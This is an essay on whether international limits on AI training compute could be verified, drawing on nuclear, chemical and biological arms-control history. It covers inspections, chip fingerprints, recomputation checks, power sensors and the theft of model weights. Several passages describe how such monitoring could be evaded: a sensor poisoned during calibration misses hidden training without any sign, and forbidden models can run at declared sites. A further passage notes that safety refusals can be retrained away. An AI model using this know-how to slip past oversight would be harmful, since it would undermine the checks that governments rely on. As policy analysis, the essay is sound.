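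The growth of the largest runs strengthens the case for thresholds, at least while there is no ban. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and the computation needed for any given capability falls threefold, new capabilities will usually appear first in a very large run. Under the eight-month assumption, governments would have more than three years before anyone could reproduce the result at a site too small for satellites to detect. A treaty that stopped the largest runs would remove this warning, and the first model with a dangerous capability might then come from a small secret cluster.

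Defenders of compute limits can also lower the threshold, but only until it reaches hardware that ordinary people own. Barnett, who works at MIRI and supports limits on training, accepts that compute rules would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. MIRI's plan would therefore restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, as well as large training runs.

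Some evidence suggests that limits on training compute could slow the fall in the amount needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more in larger runs. In one comparison, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. A violator with a small cluster would therefore gain less from methods like these. Researchers under a cap might also fail to discover such methods, since Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

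That evidence has gaps. The experiments behind the 88% figure stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10<sup>23</sup>. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A cap on large runs would do little to stop people from improving their data.

A ban on research would be difficult to check because research doesn't need a large building that inspectors could find. MIRI's researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

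Interviews would reveal much less if AI systems did the research. Tadepalli models whether AI progress could then keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli does not regard that figure as a probability, and the model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments. If progress did accelerate this way, the halving time would get shorter, and a treaty that lowered its thresholds at the historical rate would lower them too slowly.

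## Telling permitted from forbidden use at a visible site

Finding a large data centre does not show whether its owner is keeping an agreement, just as satellite photographs of Soviet biological plants did not prove what the plants made. Premise 4 requires that observers can tell forbidden use from permitted use. With older weapons, observers often could not do this from outside the site, and the owner often had good reasons not to let them in.

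### Distinguishability and integration

Daley draws on work by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, who compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. They describe each technology by its distinguishability and its integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly an owner can convert it between the two uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky for the owner, because inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others.

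| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since about 1970) | Inspectors would see too much, but states can often check from a distance (warships) |
| Hard to distinguish | States need close inspection and can usually tolerate it (nuclear material) | States need close inspection and cannot tolerate it (biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons) |

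Rockets provide some of the best evidence, because their military and civilian uses became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites, while missiles were in silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the first agreements to limit long-range missiles followed.

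As spacecraft became more manoeuvrable, their permitted and forbidden uses became harder to tell apart, because one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In one of them, the Soviet side wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

The pattern is suggestive, but Vaynman and Volpe themselves graded the technologies, and some of their categories contain very few cases. The worst category includes one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support for their theory because its verification is so poor.

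Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a rival explanation for the rockets, attributing the change after 1964 to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply, in effect, that American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962 and lacked only a way to tell what they were for. Both changes probably helped. For AI, Coe and Vaynman's explanation suggests investing in better sensors, while Vaynman and Volpe's suggests making permitted and forbidden computing look different.

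### What else inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. Let τ be the probability that the rival detects an attempt to arm in a given period. If τ is below some minimum, cheating pays. If inspections push it above some maximum, they reveal so many weaknesses that the rival would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

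τ<sub>min</sub> ≤ τ ≤ τ<sub>max</sub>

The minimum level of inspection, τ<sub>min</sub>, rises if a state can arm quickly or would gain much by doing so. The maximum, τ<sub>max</sub>, falls if the state keeps other secrets near the places that inspectors need to see. When τ<sub>min</sub> is above τ<sub>max</sub>, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

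Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to look there. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. The US government took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

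Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. But it accepted limits on battleships, which needed no inspectors because the ships took years to build in the open.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a more hopeful example. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. These inspections were somewhat less likely to detect violations but protected far more secrets.

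The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, which is evidence that the trade-off is common. We can't infer from it how much of the arming the trade-off caused, because the governments had many other reasons to distrust one another.

### Silos, enrichment plants, pesticide plants and fermenters

| Site | Can observers tell what it is for? | What else might inspectors learn? | What states accepted |
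|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Yes, mostly by satellite | Little, if they stay outside | Limits, at first without inspectors |
| Enrichment plant | Usually only from inside | Centrifuge designs, but little about other forces | Regular inspections |
| Pesticide plant | Usually only from inside | Trade secrets | Inspections with limits on length and number |
| Fermenter | Often not even from inside | Trade secrets and biodefence work | No inspections |

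The nuclear case fits both theories well. An American official argued in 1967 that governments could often locate a nuclear plant on their own but could rarely tell what went on inside without inspecting it. West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets but accepted inspections, which also helped reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The trade-off would be worse at later stages of a bomb programme. Coe and Vaynman point out that turning fissile material into a weapon is a small job that a state could do at many military bases and disguise as conventional explosives testing. They use this to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

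It is harder to explain why governments agreed to inspect pesticide plants but not biotechnology sites, since the chemical industry is at least as widespread. Vaynman and Volpe treat chemical technology as having few uses because only specialised military units handled chemical weapons, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of the armed forces. But they describe biological weapons in the same way. The better explanation may be that inspectors can detect more at a pesticide plant, because nerve agents leave lasting traces, while a fermenter can switch products. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, inspecting a pesticide plant would then provide more detection for each secret exposed than inspecting a biotechnology site.

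### Where data centres fall

Daley places data centres somewhere between silos and fermenters. The centres are easy to see, but the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or analyse intelligence for the armed forces, and the owner can switch between these uses very quickly by loading different software.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their worst category. They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and that AI will be so widely used that states will refuse to show inspectors their code. They suggest that governments try to restrict behaviour instead of capabilities, although this would mean responding only after harm has occurred.

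Their forecast is about agreements on military uses of AI. Under a limit on training compute, inspectors have an easier question to answer, because they only need to know whether a training run above the limit took place, not what the model is for. The consultants of 1946 simplified the nuclear problem in a similar way when they proposed banning every national enrichment plant, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still have to distinguish a large training run from everything else the chips might be doing.

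Secrecy remains a problem because a monitor checking a training run could learn sensitive information. Daley's examples include how fast a state can mobilise computing power, which sites support national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

### Checking declared computing

Baker and colleagues split verification into four questions: whether the declared work took place as described, whether it complied with the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are hidden data centres, which is the only question that requires a search.

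Inspectors could begin by counting chips to estimate how much computation a site could have done. For example, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The owner then has to account for that total. If inspectors can estimate the total only to within 5%, about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could go undetected. That would not matter much under a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup>, but it is 16 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Inspectors have the same problem measuring plutonium at large reprocessing plants.

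The owner's account would come from logs of what ran on which chips and when. An owner could falsify these, so inspectors would need something to check them against. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a short fingerprint of those weights. Any change to the weights would completely change the fingerprint, but the fingerprint does not reveal the weights. The developer would later give inspectors a full record of the training run, and they would check that the training it describes produces the saved snapshots.

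They could do this by repeating parts of the run. *SciCheck* (2026) describes such a system for training runs by scientists:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves the weights at the boundaries.
2. After each pass through the training data, the developer publishes a fingerprint that commits to all of these saved weights.
3. A random number that did not exist before the commitment selects the segments for checking.
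4. The checker reruns those segments from their starting weights and compares the results with the committed ones.

The order matters because a developer who knew the selection in advance could run only those segments honestly. Even an honest rerun will differ slightly from the original, because calculations on these chips are not perfectly repeatable, so the checker measures the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

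A cryptographic proof could in principle replace the rerun, but *OVIG* (2026) finds that current methods still require a lot of computation and are hard to use at scale for routine training of large models.

The inspecting side may not trust reports from the owner's chips, so several designs use separate devices. One kind copies the data travelling between chips or in and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record this traffic for later checks. Engineers could also connect the two sides' equipment only through optical splitters, which copy a light signal without electronics that either side might tamper with.

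Other devices measure the electricity that a chip uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned to recognize permitted work, in this case idling and running a finished model, and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The software had no access to the model or its data, so this method is much less intrusive than having an inspector read code.

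The sensor's weakness is that someone must first record samples that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work that set the alarm level, the system missed every sample from one test of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The tests also used a small model on one chip, and did not include an owner who adapted to the detector. Earlier systems that learned from labelled examples of training were 97 to 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but one detected only 43% of training disguised in a way that was absent from its examples.

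| Check | What it could establish | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The most work a site could have done | Possible with inspectors, but no international body does it |
| Usage logs | What the owner says the chips did | Available, but easy to falsify without other evidence |
| Snapshots saved by chips | Whether the logs fit the training run | Still a proposal for treaty use |
| Random recomputation | Whether declared training took place | Research systems exist, but not a treaty-scale data centre that both sides trust |
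| Security features in chips | What software a chip ran | Suitable for checks on single chips |
| Network devices | What data moved between chips | Early designs |
| Current sensors | Whether a chip is training | Laboratory tests on single chips |

In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that snapshots were one to five years away. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, security features in chips cannot yet verify a full frontier training run, although Nvidia has said that a future generation will support larger groups of chips.

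Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, such as that a treaty would have to cover secret military work.

Most proposals therefore rely on human inspectors. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, while only three would rerun declared work. If the checks leave too much doubt, inspectors could have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off. That would be reliable, but it would also stop the permitted work that the other checks are supposed to protect.

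### How many checks are enough

Inspectors cannot repeat everything, but a random sample can tell them a lot. Suppose that a fraction p of the declared pieces of work breaks the rules, and inspectors check n pieces at random. The chance that they find nothing wrong is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a fraction p of the work at a data centre breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When p is 3/n, this is about e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%. If no check fails, inspectors can therefore be 95% confident that less than 3/n of the work breaks the rules. With 300 checks the limit is 1%, and with 10,000 it is 0.03%, whatever the size of the data centre.

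It matters anyway, because a treaty would limit the amount of forbidden training, not its share of a site's work. If C is all the work that a data centre does in a year and Q is the smallest run that matters, inspectors need to rule out a share of Q/C. The number of checks is then

n = 3C / Q

The table applies this to sites that run at 40% of peak speed all year.

| Smallest run that matters (FLOP) | Checks a year, 100,000 H100s | Checks a year, 1 million H100s |
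|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Under 5 | 38 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 38 | 380 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 380 | 3,800 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 3,800 | 38,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a falling threshold to weaken monitoring at known sites less than it weakens the search for hidden ones, because inspectors can monitor each chip individually. That seems right for sensors, but random checks require steadily more resources as Q falls. They also require more for training than for answers to customers, because a single answer may need only a few chips to reproduce, while a segment of a large training run may need thousands that constantly exchange results.

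The rule assumes that a check always detects a violation. If it does so only half the time, inspectors need twice as many checks. Checks can also produce false alarms: if one honest rerun in 10,000 fails to match, 38,000 checks a year would lead to about four false accusations. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies. Sampling covers only what the owner declares, so inspectors still need chip counts or sensors to detect undeclared work.

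### Whether better monitoring helps

Daley supports monitoring large training runs for now, but argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that can find a forbidden run in a site's records may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. Because the records will last, site owners also have to consider what future AI systems might infer from them. They respond by sharing less, which makes the other side doubt them and ask for more access, and this worries the owners further.

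Domestic politics can make this worse. In a history of nuclear test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, Gallagher finds that the dominant American assumptions about verification made stable agreement harder. Daley concludes from this history that what counts as "adequate" verification is settled politically, as when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven.

Opponents of a full test ban, for instance, stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on the geology and on whether the digging would reveal the test. *The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article on the debate, accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainty and identifies the unwillingness of several American administrations as the main obstacle. Opponents could easily misrepresent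 the uncertainty about AI sensors too. Kimpson's silent failure is a real defect that engineers should fix, but an opponent could present it as proof that no sensor will ever work.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject arms control for AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and, hours later, a phishing campaign, and an inspector counting equipment would notice no change. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise. According to a note at the end of the paper, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section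 containing the argument about counting.

The point about legal briefs and phishing is a strong objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training, since a large run uses chips and power whatever the model will do later. Their alternative also depends on keeping track of chips, and they give examples of restricted chips being diverted, or rented to Chinese customers through cloud services. Inspectors inside data centres could presumably see more of this than customs officers do. The fear of unequal compliance is more serious, but it is also the usual reason for wanting verification. With reciprocal inspections, neither government would have to rely on the other's courts.

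Baker and colleagues answer Daley's worry about spying more directly. Sensitive data would go into a small computer cluster that both sides had inspected and secured, and only a tiny amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. Harack and colleagues add that better verification tends to give governments more options, and cite the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

That treaty also supports Daley's argument, because the final inspections succeeded by revealing less than the original proposal would have. Better monitoring helps if it improves detection more than it exposes secrets. Daley says this requires filterability, meaning that the owner can confirm what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. In Daley's view, nobody has shown that this is possible against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues agree that, without much more research, owners could probably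 get around most of the technical checks.

Daley therefore wants governments, laboratories and chip makers to test these systems together before anyone negotiates a treaty, measuring both what they detect and what information they leak. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban, but that work took two decades. Even the five years that Harack and colleagues propose may be slow. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train today would take less than 10<sup>25</sup> in five years, and inspectors would need almost 200 times as many random checks to rule it out at the same site.

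## When the product is easier to hide than the plant

Inspectors at a data centre look for training in progress. If they miss it, the violator ends up with a trained model, which may be much easier to hide than the data centre. Premise 5 therefore depends on what others can still find after training ends.

Robert Oppenheimer told American senators that a finished bomb would be very hard to find. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Block That Bomb*, a senator asked him in a closed hearing on 5 December 1945 whether radiation detectors could catch a smuggled bomb. Oppenheimer replied that the best tool for searching the cellars of Washington would be a screwdriver, to open the crates. The Belfer Center's *The Armageddon Test* dates a similar exchange to 1946. Early that year, Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which concentrated on mines and plants.

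From 1954, US customs officers used secret radiation detectors at a few ports of entry, mainly in New York, to look for smuggled nuclear bombs without opening every crate. As far as anyone knows, the detectors found no bombs in 16 years, although they reacted to ore samples and quack medical devices containing radium. They could detect weapons-grade uranium only from within a few feet, because it gives off far less radiation than plutonium. Perhaps nobody tried to smuggle a bomb, so the record doesn't show how many the detectors would have missed.

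### Four products compared

The sizes below are rough. The chemical figure is the low end of Tucker's range, and the last row assumes a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each.

| Product | Size | How long it lasts | Can the holder copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile metal, one significant quantity | About half a litre of plutonium, or 1.5 litres of highly enriched uranium | Far longer than any treaty | No |
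| Chemical arsenal | 80 tonnes, or about three shipping containers | Months to decades, depending on the agent | No |
| Seed culture | A vial | Years | Yes, in days or weeks |
| Model weights | One terabyte, on a drive that fits in a pocket | Indefinitely, though newer models overtake it | Yes, in hours |

Nobody can hold more uranium or plutonium than the world's plants have produced, so inspectors who watched production know how much to look for, even if they don't know where it is. There is no such limit for a pathogen culture or a file of model weights, because the holder can always make more without going back to the plant.

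### Iran's missing uranium

Inspectors know unusually well how much enriched uranium Iran made. When Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The total is between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency could be this precise because it had visited the enrichment plants at Fordow on 10 June and Natanz on 11 June, as its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records.

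The stock takes up little space. Iran kept it as uranium hexafluoride, which in solid form would fill about 130 litres, less than a bathtub. Iran has to spread it among many containers to avoid an accidental chain reaction. Scientific American's *Trump wants Iran’s ‘nuclear dust’* compares the likely containers to large scuba tanks. On 9 June 2025 a satellite photographed a truck taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief* (2026). Analysts believe the containers held highly enriched uranium.

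On the day the attacks began, Iran's foreign minister told the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. The IAEA replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. Iran has not since told the agency where the material is.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that almost half of the uranium enriched to 60% had been in the Isfahan tunnels and was probably still there, Crellin (2026) reports. Grossi called this a best estimate, because inspectors could not check their seals. The agency had seen regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), but such images can't show what the vehicles carried.

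The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In June the IAEA told governments that it could provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium.

In its newest report, sent to governments on 13 November, the agency was still asking Iran to account for the uranium and was "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared this plant the day before the 2025 attacks began. The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, so inspectors may be unable to find even a declared plant.

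Iran says that talks on inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but 17 months had passed without one. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

Olli Heinonen, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department from 2005 to 2010, warned soon after the 2025 attacks that only intelligence could find the uranium. *Where are Iran's 900 pounds of enriched uranium?* (Mojtahedi, 2025) reports his estimate that a workshop with about 1,000 centrifuges could finish enriching enough for a first weapon in days. That is plausible because uranium already enriched to 60% needs little more work to reach weapons grade. Heinonen estimated that the whole process, including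 making the metal parts, would take about a month if Iran still had the necessary technicians.

In Iran, scale did make production easier to verify. Inspectors watched Iran make the 60% uranium in large plants, and governments had four years to respond before the attacks. While they had access, inspectors could also check the finished stock by counting containers and inspecting seals. Once they lost access, their earlier inspections showed how much uranium might be missing but couldn't help anyone find it. A treaty that lets a state build up such a stock therefore depends on inspectors keeping access during a crisis, when the state has the most reason to end it.

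### Plutonium that nobody counted

Even the upper limit on how much plutonium a country has made may be uncertain. In 1992 North Korea told inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams in a single operation. Samples suggested several operations, and American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors knew where North Korea's large reactor was, but they had not been there when it made the plutonium.

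Even a government with full access to its own records can be unsure how much plutonium it has. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium that showed about 2.8 tonnes, or 350 significant quantities, more on paper than in storage. The department mostly blamed measurement and accounting errors. Independent estimates of Russia's weapons plutonium are uncertain by about 8 tonnes either way, or 1,000 significant quantities.

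These errors hardly matter while both countries have thousands of warheads. If they agreed to keep only a few dozen, or none, a hidden stock within the margin of error could decide a war. Specialists have proposed estimating a reactor's past output from the changes radiation has caused in its permanent parts. This would reduce the margin of error but not show where the plutonium is now.

### Copying and stealing weights

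Developers make model weights in large plants, as states make fissile material, but anyone who has the weights can copy them faster than a laboratory can culture a microbe. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about an hour and a half.

Copying a model also leaves the original in place. If someone steals uranium, the owner eventually finds that some is missing, but an AI company that finds all its files intact still cannot rule out theft. The OPCW can confirm that a state has destroyed a tonne of nerve agent, but inspectors could not verify that a violator had given up a forbidden model, because nobody can prove that a deleted file was the last copy.

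Many developers publish their models' weights, and the best of these models are only a few months behind the closed ones. A government that wanted a capable model could often just wait for a developer to publish one. A later agreement cannot recall weights that have already been published.

Unpublished weights have also leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA models, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. The French developer Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that an employee at one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither leak required an elaborate break-in. A 2024 RAND study led by Sella Nevo identified 38 ways to attack the security of weights, and concluded that AI companies could not stop the most capable state hackers without help from governments. The short list of known cases is weak evidence that weights are safe, because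 a spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

Theft of a trained model matters for the scale test because the thief doesn't need to do a training run. The only large facility involved belongs to the victim, who may have complied with every rule. A limit on training compute therefore needs good security at permitted data centres, or it partly protects a race to steal models.

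*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring that centre closely. It lists protection against theft among the measures governments need to start on early. It also proposes letting chips exchange data quickly within a small group but only slowly with the outside. This limit is meant to stop the group from joining a larger training run, but it could also slow the theft of weights. For example, a link that carries one megabit per second could deliver answers to roughly 1,500 conversations at once but would take two months to send out R1's weights. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

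The same work considers building models that refuse to help anyone violate an agreement. This might restrain an ordinary user, but it seems much less useful against a thief, who could retrain the model using a small fraction of the original compute.

### Chips needed to run a finished model

Supporters of compute limits can reply that stolen weights do nothing until someone runs them, and that running a model at large scale takes many chips. The strength of this reply depends on what the thief wants to do with the model.

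An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so R1's weights alone need at least nine H100s. In practice an operator would probably use two standard servers with eight chips each, for a total of 16, which is also the most that MIRI's draft would allow together outside a monitored site. A larger model would need more. *Mechanisms to Verify* uses a group of 128 chips to illustrate its bandwidth limit. That number is only an example, but 16 to 128 chips per copy is a reasonable rough range.

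One copy of a model can handle many conversations at once. DeepSeek reported that over one day in February 2025, an average of about 1,800 chips produced 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. That is roughly 50 simultaneous conversations per chip. At that rate, ten million conversations would take about 200,000 chips, so a public service for a whole country would still need large data centres.

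A secret project needs far less computation. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites seem able to identify, could hold 500,000 such conversations at once. AI agents that work on research for hours use much more computation than a chat, and the best models may be larger than R1. But even if each agent needed a hundred times as much computation as a chat, the site could run about 5,000 of them day and night. The reply is therefore stronger for mass deployment than for secret research or hacking.

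A government might not need a secret site, because it could run a forbidden model in a declared data centre that already serves customers. Inspectors would expect to see a finished model running there, and Kimpson's current sensor would raise no alarm because it classifies this as permitted work. Inspectors would have to establish which model was running. Baker and colleagues propose checking that outputs came from the declared model, but only for uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. Their plan would not cover a few copies of a stolen model.

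### How early detection must come

If others can find neither the weights nor a small group of chips running them, they have to stop the training. Let R be the time governments need to respond after they detect a violation. With n chips that each perform r operations per second, the run reaches the limit Q after Q / (n × r), so the latest useful moment for detection is

D = Q / (n × r) − R

after the start. The table uses a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

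| H100s | Length of run | Latest detection if a response takes 30 days | If a response takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 289 days | Day 259 | Day 199 |
| 320,000 | 90 days | Day 60 | The day it starts |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | A day before it starts | Two months before it starts |

Governments would have to agree on what happened before they responded, and doing both within thirty days would be quick. At the largest sites, detecting a violation during the training run may therefore be too late unless the response is arranged in advance, for example by giving an inspector the authority to have the chips switched off.

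Even these deadlines are too generous, because developers save the weights regularly during training. If governments stop a 90-day run after 60 days, two-thirds of the work survives in a file. The violator could finish the run elsewhere in a year with about 26,000 H100s, a third of the number needed to do the whole run in a year. To leave the violator with no more than a tenth of the training, governments would have to detect and stop the run within nine days, so a one-month goal like the IAEA's for highly enriched uranium would be too slow.

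A rule about deployment gives inspectors more time. One rule that Baker and colleagues discuss would require tests before a developer could deploy a model on a large scale. Inspectors could enforce this rule after training had ended, while the developer was still preparing a large service. The rule would offer little protection if the danger came from a few thousand copies working in secret.

Another way to gain time is to make the violation occur earlier, as Daley's imagined agreement does by requiring owners to declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors who found an undeclared run could act before it crossed the threshold if they had good evidence that it would. Daley assumes that neither government expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that did would have a strong reason to refuse early warning, since it would value surprise more than reassurance.

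At declared sites, this calls for continuous monitoring and a response agreed in advance. At an undeclared site nobody is monitoring the chips, so the best chance to detect a violation is while the owner is still buying chips and putting up the building.
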